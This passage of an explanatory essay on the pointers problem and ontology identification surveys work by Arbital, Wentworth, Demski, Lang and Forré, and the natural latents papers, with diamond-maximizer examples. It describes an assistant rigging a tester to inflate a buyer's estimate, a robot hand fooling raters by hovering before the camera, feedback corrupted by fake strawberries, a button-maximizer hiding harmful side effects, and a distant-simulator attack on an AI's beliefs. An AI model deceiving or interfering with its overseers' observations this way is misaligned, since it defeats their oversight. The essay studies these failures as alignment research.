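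ARC expects its approach to accept a strawberry that a robot picked in a field and to reject an atom-by-atom replica. A strawberry's colour, seeds and flavour normally occur together because of its ancestry, but in the replica they occur together because a machine copied them. A similar rule would fail for a diamond maximizer, which has to make most of its diamond by new methods. Diamond may be an easier case, however, because its hardness, refractive index and heat conduction all follow from the crystal itself. The crystal is therefore plausibly their latest common cause, whether it formed underground or in a laboratory.

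### Several matches, and whom to ask

Searches by structure and by cause can both return more than one match. If the agent treats the matches as uncertain and maximizes a weighted average, it can end up making something other than diamond. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to "carbon crystal" and 0.3 to "clear stone that passes a thermal tester". It can make either 1,000 kilograms of diamond, which satisfies both, or 5,000 kilograms of moissanite, which satisfies only the second. The diamond scores 1,000 and the moissanite scores 1,500, so the agent makes moissanite.

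| Plan | Carbon crystal (0.7) | Passes the tester (0.3) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make diamond | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Make moissanite | 0 kg | 5,000 kg | 1,500 kg |

The agent makes moissanite, although it thinks this is probably the wrong substance. Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers instead, especially when the matches require different plans.

The way the agent asks for clarification matters. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could test the two readings of "strawberry" by making a plastic one and watching whether the user presses the button. If the fake is convincing, the user presses it, and the AI takes this as evidence that the user meant the fake. The experiment corrupts the feedback it was meant to collect. The agent would do better to describe the alternatives in detail and ask the programmers which one they want before it makes anything.

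A more basic objection is that the agent must first find its programmers, and it might lose track of them when it revises its physics, which is also when it needs their help. Yudkowsky's critic expected it to relearn who they are. Arbital suggests identifying them structurally, as the agents who caused the AI's code. This definition refers to a past event, so someone who later steals a keyboard doesn't count as a programmer. It still requires a world model in which the program can recognise an agent and trace the origin of code, which demands much more than recognising a tetrahedron.

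There may be ways around this circularity. The agent could keep its old model, in which it knows where the programmers are, until they have answered its questions about the new one. The programmers could also read the new model themselves and identify the diamonds in it, though Arbital notes that they might have to do this after every change of ontology. Both approaches require the agent to delay acting on a better theory, which is easier to arrange for a machine with limited tasks than for one trying to convert the universe into diamond as fast as it can.

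### Distant simulators

A definition in terms of causes has an odder weakness, which is that the goal depends on what the agent believes is causing its sense data. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how a superintelligence elsewhere in the universe might manipulate that belief by running many simulations of AIs like this one, with the same sense data. If there are a million such copies and the AI considers itself equally likely to be any of them or the original, it gives odds of a million to one in favor of being in a simulation. The most probable cause of its diamond pictures is then something the simulator has chosen inside its own computer.

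The simulator influences the AI only because the AI reasons about what such a being would do, so the simulator never needs to send a signal to Earth. According to Arbital, the attack should work by default if three conditions hold: the AI reasons about the causes of its senses as part of the world, it expects distant superintelligences to want influence over its future and to act on correlations between their choices and its beliefs about them, and its goal depends on what it believes about its surroundings. Running the copies would take few resources compared with what the simulator might gain.

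Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* proposes building the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about alien minds. That would be difficult, since an AI might start thinking about them just by wondering why nobody has detected extraterrestrial life. Christiano, whom Arbital credited with noticing the attack, thought it futile to try to keep a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that people can think of.

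He was more optimistic about learning. An AI convinced that it is in a simulation will keep expecting the simulator to intervene, but it should learn to stop after a hundred failed predictions. He regarded giving equal weight to every copy as a serious failure of learning in itself. AIXI doesn't weight copies equally, because its mixture includes simple predictors that don't follow the simulation argument. A predictor 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight, but it catches up after 20 observations to which it assigned twice the probability that the other did.

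Someone asked in reply to Christiano what happens if the belief is true. The distant superintelligence might really run a million copies, in which case a procedure that removes only false beliefs wouldn't remove this one. This objection has some force even against AIXI when goals are defined by causes. If the simulator never intervenes, the real world and the simulation produce the same sense data, so no failed prediction can favour one over the other. But the picture has different causes in each, so an AI that predicts its webcam perfectly could still be pursuing something in the wrong universe.

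The attack is speculative, and Christiano thought that more ordinary failures deserved attention first. The unreflective version of the diamond puzzle also excludes much of it by assuming that the agent meets no others like itself. Designers of a real system could add safeguards that don't depend on the system's beliefs about distant causes, such as a switch that acts directly on its inputs.

### Restricting what programs look like inside

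Arbital's transparent priors leave open which language the hypotheses should use. In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home (2025) doubted that anyone could design such a language by considering every universe people might turn out to live in, and proposed starting from people instead. Q Home argued that people by default care only about things they can easily understand or control, because they could never have come to value anything else. The things people value must therefore behave fairly simply, whatever the true physics is.

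Q Home proposes that designers list the properties that make something easy to follow, such as moving slowly, smoothly and without jumps. The AI first looks for a world model made only of variables with all these properties. It then repeatedly relaxes the requirements a little and looks for a model that predicts better. This produces a series of models, from simple to complicated, in which people can find the objects they want to talk about. The AI treats anything too strange to fit as noise, which it must predict but needn't include in any goal.

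Under this principle, the most likely things to care about are images of diamonds and the clouds of atoms that people call diamonds. Individual atoms come next, then the photons that bounce off a diamond, and last the quantum entanglements between its atoms and other objects. This rules out many absurd candidates, but it doesn't solve the original problem of telling a diamond from an image of one, because the two are tied for first.

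Q Home's example from computer games shows the same thing. A player who wants unlimited lives can search the game's memory by losing a life, discarding every variable that didn't decrease, and repeating this until few are left. Often two remain, the real number of lives and the number shown on the screen. If they always change together, the player can't tell them apart by watching, but can by overwriting one at a time, because changing the number on the screen doesn't keep the character alive. A causal model lets the agent do the equivalent test on a diamond by imagining changes to the stone or its picture. In the model, removing the stone changes the picture, but altering the picture doesn't change the stone.

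*Half-baked idea*, an earlier post by Q Home, addresses the problem that an AI looking for things that move like the animals on its camera might find only the moving shapes on the screen. It proposes preferring the model that contains the most things that move this way, because the world contains many animals that never appear on camera. The proposal also needs a limit on the complexity of the models, because otherwise the AI could invent more objects. Q Home left the choice of limit open.

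A commenter objected that the listed properties might fit atoms or body cells as well as the animals, and that the method left too much of the work to whoever wrote the list. Q Home replied that the aim was a model in which real strawberries, pictures of strawberries and things that merely correlate with strawberries are easy to tell apart, so that people can choose among them, and that this was narrower than teaching an AI human values.

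In a later exchange, the proposal became a restriction on the programs themselves. If a simple program can describe dog-shaped patches of pixels, another program with a similar internal structure should be able to describe the physical things that cause them, and the dogs would be easy to find in that second program. The argument holds that if no such program existed, physical dogs in the sense people care about wouldn't exist either. Someone suggested using a branch of information theory that sorts programs by the sets of data they generate, but two programs can generate the same set of dog videos even if one contains recognisable dogs and the other describes only atoms. The proposal still needs a way to measure how similar two programs are internally, and a way to identify the same diamond in both.

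## Values as functions of unobserved variables in a person's model of the world

Q Home's proposal relies on people's own models of the world, which can be wrong. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) asked what an AI should do when it serves someone else's goal and that goal refers to things in that person's model. The designers of a diamond maximizer can choose how to define diamond, but they can't choose another person's model of the world.

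### A person as an ideal agent

Wentworth replaced the person with a textbook agent that has no biases and never contradicts itself. Its world model is a causal graph like Arbital's Bayesian networks. The agent sits outside the world it acts on, updates its probabilities correctly and takes the action a that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(a)]

where X stands for all the variables in the graph and u is the utility function. The term do(a) means that the agent sets its action to a and follows the arrows forward to the effects.

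Most of the variables in X are latent. They represent things a person infers rather than observes, such as trees, cars and other people, and these are the things the person cares about. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

A graph of the whole world would be too large to write out, so the agent stores a rule for generating variables and applies it only where a question requires, a technique programmers call lazy evaluation. The agent doesn't have to calculate its whole utility either. If u(X) = Σ_i f_i(X_i) and a decision affects only X₃, every other term is the same for all the options, so the agent need only compare the expected values of f₃(X₃). In a later review of the post, Wentworth wrote that he values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai but never has to think about it, because almost nothing he does predictably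 affects that person.

People want the world to be good, not just to believe that it is. But "good" depends on variables in their models, and the world may contain nothing that matches those variables. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Convincing this person that the ghosts are happy would not give them what they want, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would.

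The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth chose the name because latent variables feel, from the inside, like pointers to real objects. Some probably are, since an alien with a very different model could still notice that trees have a lot in common, so examining one gives information about others. Other latent variables, such as "ghost" or "perpetual motion machine", probably point to nothing. Wentworth considered the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

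### A buyer, a stone and an assistant

A small example separates a person's utility from that person's estimate of it. A buyer assigns a utility of 100 to owning a stone if it is diamond and 0 if it isn't. The buyer's model has two variables, the stone and the reading on a tester, with an arrow from the first to the second. The stone has an even chance of being diamond. The tester shows "diamond" for 90% of diamonds and for 10% of other stones, so

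P(diamond | "diamond" reading) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The buyer's expected utility is therefore 90 after a "diamond" reading and 10 after the other reading, but the utility itself is either 100 or 0, and the buyer may never learn which. Wentworth's review describes a similar case, in which someone pays to have their name engraved on a plaque that will be launched out of the solar system. They would mind if the engraver left the name off, but they might never find out.

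Now suppose an assistant can act before the buyer looks at the tester, and the buyer won't know what it did. It can do nothing, swap the stone for one from a supplier whose stones are 80% diamonds, or rig the tester to show "diamond" for every stone.

| Assistant's action | Chance of diamond | Buyer's average estimate | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Exchange the stone | 80% | 69.2 | 80 |
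| Rig the tester | 50% | 90 | 50 |

An assistant that maximizes the buyer's estimate rigs the tester. This is like taping a photograph over the webcam, except that the assistant fools the buyer instead of itself. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) says that an assistant's action interferes with observation if it leaves the person's observations less informative about the state of the world than another available action would. Rigging the tester is interference because the reading no longer depends on the stone, but exchanging the stone isn't, because the tester still works.

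The assistant could instead describe the three actions and let the buyer rank them. A buyer who knows the tester is rigged will ignore it and expect 50, so exchanging the stone ranks highest, at 80.

That ranking is only as good as the buyer's model. If the supplier has switched to moissanite and only 5% of its stones are now diamond, exchanging the stone has an expected utility of 80 in the buyer's model but 5 in the model of an assistant that knows about the switch. To calculate the 5, the assistant needs a variable in its own model that matches the buyer's "diamond", which it has if the buyer means a crystal of carbon.

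But the buyer might never have heard of moissanite, and might divide all clear stones into diamond, which is hard and conducts heat well, and glass, which is softer and conducts it poorly. Moissanite passes the buyer's tests for diamond but contains silicon, so these categories don't make clear whether its utility is 100 or 0. The assistant may know everything about the stone's chemistry and still not know whether the buyer's estimate is right.

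### Pictures, actions and behaviour

Wentworth gave a grimmer version of the rigged tester, in which an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures probably don't show it, so the person ranks this world about as high as one without a genocide. If some pictures do include news footage of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It can make this mistake without intending to deceive, because it doesn't yet know what to draw attention to.

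People could rank actions instead, which works for the stone because the buyer can follow every step. But people couldn't work out all the effects of a powerful AI's plan, and would get some wrong. The plan might also involve things that their models don't contain, as a genetic engineering programme would for a premodern farmer asked to approve it. Giving people better models would help, but it is hard to say what "better" means for variables that nobody observes.

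An AI could also ignore what people say and infer their values from what they do. Wentworth argued that this leaves much undetermined even for his ideal agent, because the agent's choices depend on its estimates and reveal nothing about how it values things it can't affect. For example, he cares about the happiness of people he will never meet, but none of his choices show it. A commenter suggested looking at donations to distant causes. Another replied that people often don't act on their values, and that a single purchase is consistent with many different values. A person who spends $15 on almonds might value almonds, protein, or a snack that is easy to eat while driving.

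The last difficulty on Wentworth's list is error in the person's own model. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt had warned that an AI with a faulty model of people could infer the wrong values. Wentworth thought the problem was more fundamental, because even a perfect AI would have to deal with the faults in the person's model. An AI that adopted the buyer's division of clear stones into diamond and glass would make bad predictions about moissanite, which is neither, but an AI that kept its own chemical categories might have nothing to use as input to the buyer's utility function.

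### Demski's variations

Readers of Wentworth's post saw different parts of it as the main problem. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) distinguishes five problems, all of which matter because a goal that is only approximately right tends to fail when a system optimizes it hard. Each has a counterpart in the buyer's case.

| Demski's subproblem | What it asks | The buyer's case |
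|---|---|---|
| Amplified values | What would people judge if they could think further and faster? | The buyer's verdict on a million stones, with time to examine each |
| Compressed pointers | How can a short instruction get a system to learn human values? | Telling the assistant only to find out what the buyer wants |
| Identifiability | Which values does the evidence single out? | The buyer wants diamonds, or wants to avoid them and always chooses badly |
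| Ontology mismatch | What do the values refer to in a different model? | Whether moissanite counts |
| Wireheading and manipulation | What stops a system from making its goal easier to meet? | Talking the buyer into preferring glass |

The identifiability row is based on a result by Stuart Armstrong. The same behaviour fits many combinations of values and mistakes. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because reversing both a person's values and how they choose gives an explanation that fits the same behaviour and is almost as simple. People can work out what others want, so they must have some prior knowledge that designers would have to supply to an AI.

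Demski took ontology mismatch to be Wentworth's main subject and illustrated it with depression. People talk about depression as one hidden thing that causes symptoms like low mood and poor sleep, but many psychologists think it is a set of conditions that reinforce one another. An AI could model all these conditions and the links between them without having a single variable for depression. If its goal were to help people who can only think of depression as one hidden thing, it shouldn't settle for convincing them that their depression is gone, but it would also do a poor job if it used their cruder model.

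Wentworth would look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubted that a good one always exists, and wanted a system that fails gracefully when it doesn't. He proposed starting from the beliefs of the people the AI is helping. Someone may believe that an eminent psychiatrist judges depression better than they do, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. People can likewise believe that an AI's estimates track the truth about depression. The AI should then pursue their values using models that they believe track what they care about. The estimates have to track the truth as these people conceive of it, because an AI that aimed to match their own estimates could succeed by fooling them.

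Suppose the buyer consults a laboratory that they think is right about 99% of stones of either kind. If the tester shows "diamond" and the laboratory disagrees, the odds that the stone is diamond are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%, so the buyer defers to the laboratory. The buyer doesn't need to translate between the laboratory's concepts and their own, but they do need the laboratory to be trustworthy. Demski answered that people can also inspect an AI's design and form beliefs about whether it is trying to fool them.

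He also repaired the ghost example, which had confused readers. If there are no ghosts, then no ghosts are unhappy, and nothing seems to be wrong. So Demski imagined someone who explains nearly all their morality, including honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives, as a way to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person might

- drop the explanations and keep the values, and go on thinking that lying is bad
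- drop every value they had explained by ghosts, and keep only things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing
- sort through the values, keeping those they would have come to hold anyway and dropping those that the belief in ghosts had distorted.

An AI that could predict which of these would happen still wouldn't know what to do, because the person doesn't trust in advance the reaction they would have and would want to think carefully first. Demski called this need for philosophical help the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

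Commenters questioned how often the problem arises. One argued that most of a person's motives, such as protecting their family, don't depend on ghosts and wouldn't change. Another suggested that the AI could do whatever would please ghosts if they existed. Demski thought this suited only people who would keep believing in ghosts whatever the evidence. A third commenter pointed out that someone who lights incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like incense, so it may be unclear which values remain without the ghosts.

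Even an AI that knows what a person's values refer to might manipulate the person into changing them. It could avoid some of this manipulation by always serving the values the person has at that moment, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. Demski accepted that such an AI would be as inconsistent over time as the person is.

### Disagreement over what the problem is

Kosoy reviewed the post and restated the problem as how to translate a utility function from the user's model into the AI's. She considered this question important but not very new, since de Blanc had asked almost the same thing about a single agent that replaces its own model. She thought the post failed to account for the fact that people learn. A person is better described as having a range of hypotheses than one fixed model, so their utility function has to apply to all of those hypotheses.

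She sketched how it could. The person has a coarse model that assigns a reward r to each of its states. Every detailed hypothesis comes with a map ι from its states to the coarse ones, and the reward of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). For the buyer, the coarse states might be "the stone is diamond" and "the stone isn't diamond", while one detailed hypothesis describes the stone as atoms and another as quantum fields. The coarse model leaves many probabilities open, so it can fit many possible worlds. But it can never change, and a hypothesis without a map to it can't be considered. Someone would also have to supply the map for moissanite.

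Kosoy and Demski both thought the AI should use the person's prior beliefs as well as their utility function. If an AI concludes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that conclusion, they have no reason to trust its plans, however well it knows what they want. Some readers disliked the idea of giving an AI human beliefs, many of which are irrational. Demski replied that he meant the beliefs people would endorse on reflection. Kosoy added that an AI with the same prior as a person could still do better, because it would have different sensors and tools, including a computer.

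Another objection was that much of the problem might solve itself. A commenter argued that an advanced AI will understand English, so people can find the right variables in its model by describing what they mean. Getting the AI to care about those variables is a separate problem, which the commenter suggested calling the motivation problem. For example, a person and an alien might share the concept of human happiness after a long conversation, but the alien might still not care about it, which is a very different difficulty from the one with a child who believes in ghosts.

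Wentworth replied that even if the AI has the right concept somewhere, designers must still be able to identify it precisely enough to build a feedback signal around it. He imagined an AI trained to maximize how often someone presses a button. The person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still deliver a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

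The commenter answered that a "pointer" would then be a different thing for every listener. An obedient alien needs only a clear sentence, while others might need labelled examples, brain surgery or millennia of selective breeding, so the term seemed to cover an entire alignment scheme. Wentworth thought all these cases shared the task of specifying the thing people want and nothing else. Making a system follow the specification was outside the pointers problem.

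Someone noted in a later comment that a language model connected to a robot will pass the butter when asked, and will pick the butter on the table over butter farther away. This is good evidence that an AI can work out which ordinary object a sentence refers to. It doesn't address the button example, in which the AI understands the request perfectly.

Some of the dispute is about labels. *the pointers problem distilled*, a short summary on LessWrong, calls the problem a rephrasing of outer alignment, the task of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Demski thought one could argue for this but preferred to reserve the name "pointers problem" for the difficulty of aiming an AI at external things that may not exist. Wentworth regarded pointing to values as most of outer alignment.

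### Later restatements

In another LessWrong post, an eighteenth-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat asks a modern visitor whether animals have souls. The visitor could explain why "soul" is the wrong concept, and probably lose the altruist's attention, or could answer what the altruist really wants to know. The post's concern is an AI in the altruist's position. It argues that training makes a system's concepts only as precise as the training task requires, so designers who find the right concept inside an AI and make it the goal may be giving the AI an imprecise goal. They might do better to keep refining the concept throughout training. A commenter objected that "moral patienthood", the visitor's replacement for "soul", is about as confused.

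In 2025, Wentworth gave a broader account, in which most goals make sense only if the world contains a certain pattern. A farmer might want the newest hen to be third in the pecking order. Hens do form an approximately linear order, so the goal is clear. If they pecked one another in circles, there would be no third place, and the farmer could either try to create an order or go back to whatever reason he had for wanting it. By similar reasoning, the ghost-believer should ask what the ghosts were for. The account also suggests that many cases can be settled by checking whether the pattern exists. A goal still makes sense if the pattern has occasional exceptions. Diamond does well by this standard, since isotopes and crystal defects blur the pattern only slightly.

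The most detailed formal version is by Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe what an AI does as a list of features, each present to some degree, and assume that a person values the total:

G = Σ_ω λ_ω · R_ω

Here R_ω is how much the person likes feature ω and λ_ω is how strongly the AI's behaviour really has it. The person sees only an observation, so their feedback uses the strength ε_ω that they believe the feature has:

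G_observed = Σ_ω ε_ω · R_ω

An AI that knows ε can attribute the feedback to what the person thought they were rewarding. Lang and Forré's example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and people who watched the video rewarded it. If the AI knows that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can learn that they like grasping.

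Whether the feedback determines R depends on how varied the person's beliefs have been. Suppose the buyer may care about two features, diamond and sparkle, and gives 100 to a stone they believe has both. This fits R = (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50). If the buyer also gives 100 to a rough stone they believe is diamond without sparkle, only (100, 0) still fits. Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains when the person's beliefs linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur.

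They acknowledge that in practice nobody has a list of a person's features, so they also work out when a rougher model of the person's beliefs is good enough. Their framework is less help on the question Wentworth asked. It assumes that λ has a value for every feature and every possible course of events. That would mean there was already an answer about moissanite for the buyer who knows only diamond and glass.

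### From ideal agents to people

Wentworth's agent has perfect probabilities, a precise utility function and no biases, but an AI that tried to help it would still face the pointers problem. So correcting people's irrationality wouldn't be enough to remove the problem.

How badly this problem affects real people is less clear. A commenter on Demski's post objected that people don't have utility functions, and suggested thinking about how one would help a member of an uncontacted tribe who had asked for help. People can often do this despite large differences in belief. Wentworth's ideal agent may make the problem look worse than it is, because it can't revise its utility function when one of the function's variables turns out to refer to nothing. People do revise their values, although Demski's ghost-believer shows that they may not trust the result.

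A utility function also leaves out information that such a revision would need. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. A utility function can record how much she values each, but not that she values one for the sake of the other. The ghost-believer's three options depend on this kind of link. Two people who believe in ghosts could have the same utility function even if one is honest only for the ghosts' sake and the other also values honesty for itself. If they both stop believing in ghosts, only the first has a reason to stop being honest.

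*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) offers an account of human values that leaves more room for change, though it calls the account incomplete. It suggests that the brain models how it would like the world to be using the same concepts it uses to predict the world, so someone whose world model contains ghosts can come to care about them. When the world model changes, the brain has to fit its goals to the new one, and the resulting goals depend on how it does this. A language model trained to imitate a kind person might share that person's present goals but adapt them differently as it became more capable, because its training is unlike human learning. A commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no example to follow.

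The choice of examples also limits what the formal work shows. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell for returning repeatedly to dogs, trees and volumes of gas and very rarely discussing "friendship", "loyalty" or "goodness", although much of the debate about human values is about concepts like these. It also notes that most agents are not ideal, so two of them may form different concepts from the same surroundings because one is bad at generalizing. Its list of test cases, still being assembled, runs from a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness, and diamond would be near the easy end. A method that found the buyer's diamonds in an AI's model might still fail to find what the buyer means by a fair price.

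## Mathematical conditions under which two models share a concept

Demski doubted that a faithful translation between a person's model and an AI's always exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out conditions under which one must exist. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but explain them with different latent variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the possibility that two theories could agree on every testable prediction and have nothing in common internally. Yet people do share concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it.

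### Mediation and redundancy

The observations come in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as readings taken at two places. Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide them, and on the probability of every combination of values:

P(x₁, x₂ | Alice's model) = P(x₁, x₂ | Bob's model)

They may disagree about anything else they observe. Call Alice's latent variable A and Bob's B. Wentworth and Lorell require both to satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent's value λ is known:

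P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls. A run of sixes is a reason to expect more sixes only because it is evidence that the die favors six. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the next roll from earlier ones.

The other condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice. Each part on its own must be enough to work out her latent:

λ = f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂)

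For example, any small patch in a picture of a bicycle may be enough to tell the bicycle's colour. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

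If Alice's latent A is natural, the theorem guarantees that A is a function of Bob's latent B, whichever latent Bob chose, as long as B mediates. Anyone who knew the value of B could then calculate A without looking at the observations. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

### The proof

In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of B is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both are equal to A, so A is independent of itself given B. A quantity that is independent of itself can have only one value, so the value of B determines the value of A.

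This argument shows that any quantity that can be determined from either part alone is a function of every mediator, so Alice's latent doesn't have to be a mediator itself. This matters for diamond because the designers care about one property of a stone and don't need a variable that explains everything about it.

For the converse, note that Bob may use any mediator. X₁ is itself a mediator, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. So if A is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. The conditions are the most general possible in the sense that nothing weaker would guarantee that A is a function of Bob's latent, whichever one he uses. Weaker conditions might be enough if more were known about Bob, such as that he prefers simple concepts. The converse has to assume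 that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise, as a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* explained, a constant would qualify despite explaining nothing, because it is a function of everything.

Real cases are approximate, so the theorem has error terms, measured in bits. The mediation error ε_med is the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once B is known. The redundancy error ε_red is the average uncertainty about A that remains after seeing only one of the parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

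H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's. The proof attaches one copy of A to X₁ and another to X₂. Each copy adds its own redundancy error to the total.

### Two ends of one crystal

As an example of the conditions, let X₁ and X₂ each describe a million atoms from opposite ends of a one-carat diamond. Alice and Bob both know that the stone is a single crystal and think it equally likely to be ordinary diamond or lonsdaleite, but they don't know which way the lattice points. The candidate natural latent is the type of lattice together with its orientation to the nearest degree.

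Redundancy holds well. A million atoms are plenty to show how the layers repeat and which way they run. Suppose that local damage makes the lattice type look wrong in one sample out of 1,000. The uncertainty that remains about the type after seeing one end is

0.001 · log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 · log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits

compared with 1 bit before. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the theorem leaves at most 0.023 bits of doubt about the lattice type for someone who knows it.

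The type of lattice alone doesn't satisfy the mediation condition. The atoms vibrate around their places in the lattice, and the vibrations at the two ends are nearly independent, but the ends have other properties in common. Suppose the stone's maker used either natural carbon or pure carbon-12, with equal probability. A million atoms of natural carbon include about 10,000 of carbon-13, so either end reveals which material the maker used. The two ends therefore share one bit of information that the lattice doesn't explain. Adding the isotope ratio to the latent removes this error, and adding the temperature removes another. The full natural latent contains everything that both ends reveal, including the type of lattice.

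A diamond maximizer may need only the lattice type. Each end reveals the lattice type, so the lattice type is a function of Bob's latent if his model accounts for everything the ends share. This holds even if Alice's model ignores isotopes and temperature.

The isotope ratio behaves like the bias of a coin, which Wentworth and Lorell use in their worked example. Carol, who initially considers every bias equally likely, flips a coin 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair, and the average uncertainty about one result given the other batch of flips is only 0.058 bits. Similarly, in a stone grown from an unknown mixture of isotopes, a sample from either end reliably shows whether most of the atoms are carbon-12, but two samples give slightly different estimates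 of the exact ratio. Continuous quantities therefore have to be rounded, and some doubt remains near the boundaries between rounded values.

| Fact about the stone | Does each end reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Lattice type | Yes |
| Orientation, to the nearest degree | Almost always, because the stone is a single crystal |
| Isotope ratio, rounded | Almost always |
| Position of one particular defect | No, at most one end contains it |
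| Total mass | No |
| Mined or made in a laboratory | Only if its growth left traces throughout |
| Previous owners | No |

The theorem does not cover a crystal's provenance when the observations are samples of the crystal. If two histories would have produced the same arrangement of atoms, no sample can reveal which one happened, and Bob can have a perfect model of the crystal with no variable for its history. Whether a concept meets the theorem's conditions always depends on the choice of observations, X₁ and X₂. If Alice instead used two independent records of a sale, the owner's name might meet the conditions.

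The failure for total mass is more of a problem because the maximizer's utility function counts atoms. Two samples can show what the stone is made of but not how much of it there is. An agent would have to apply the lattice-type test to each region and add up the results, so it would also need a way to find every region in its model.

The example concerns one stone, but "diamond" is also a general category. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) handles categories with large random samples. Two sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs would give nearly the same estimate of what dogs are like in general, and given that estimate, the two sets would be roughly independent. Two large sets of diamonds would likewise give similar estimates of hardness, refractive index and the pattern of the layers. It is harder to define what makes a property of one object the same as a property of another. *A Robust Natural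 Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) began with the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car. Its theorem shows that if a latent remains natural however one changes the weights in a mixture of situations, it is natural in each of those situations.

### When a new theory predicts something else

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but the problem for a diamond maximizer arises when a theory that predicts better replaces the old one. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the two theories need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. If the old theory was right about these two parts of the world, and the new one has latents that explain how they are related, then the old theory's natural latents over them carry over to the new theory.

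A chemist who had never heard of isotopes and a nuclear physicist would predict the same repeating layers at both ends of a stone, so the theorem applies, and the chemist's distinction between diamond and lonsdaleite is a function of the physicist's latents. They would disagree about other measurements, such as the weight of a carbon-13 stone, which is heavier than the chemist expects. The theorem guarantees that the lattice type carries over to the physicist's model, but it doesn't settle whether a carbon-13 stone is the kind of diamond the chemist wanted.

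The redundancy condition also helps explain what went wrong with AIXI-atomic. That agent attributes its webcam feed to a giant computer made of classical atoms, and its goal counts only diamond outside the simulation. The agent can't tell from the feed how much of that diamond exists, since many different computers could produce the same images. The goal therefore fails the condition, and there is no reason to expect anything in the physicist's model to correspond to it. If two instruments each measure the type of lattice, however, the measured type has a counterpart in both models. In AIXI-atomic's model, it is a fact about the data in the giant computer. A goal attached to that variable would have been more likely to survive.

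But in the crystal example, X₁ and X₂ described the atoms themselves, which no webcam records. If X₁ and X₂ are instrument readings instead, the natural latent is whatever both readings reveal, and it has the same value whether they come from a diamond or from a machine that fakes them both. A commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. The theorem does not solve the problem of the taped-over webcam for those things.

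### Nearly equal predictions

Wentworth and Lorell had already found that a small disagreement about predictions can cause an enormous difference in natural latents. This is a problem because two learners would rarely agree exactly, even about X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel with a million random bits as input, X₁, and another million bits as output, X₂. A working channel copies the input exactly, and a broken one produces unrelated noise. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to it working.

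Alice's and Bob's beliefs differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, so 50 bits of evidence would turn one's beliefs into the other's. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is a constant because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits.

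Some readers thought this was how concepts ought to behave. One compared it to a short paper reporting a decisive experiment that leads neuroscientists to reorganise their whole picture of the brain. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep "working" and "broken" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latent, and assign a probability to each. Both replies describe sensible reasoning well, but they are less help to someone who wants a goal to survive a scientific discovery, because an agent watching a series of experiments could soon collect 50 bits of evidence.

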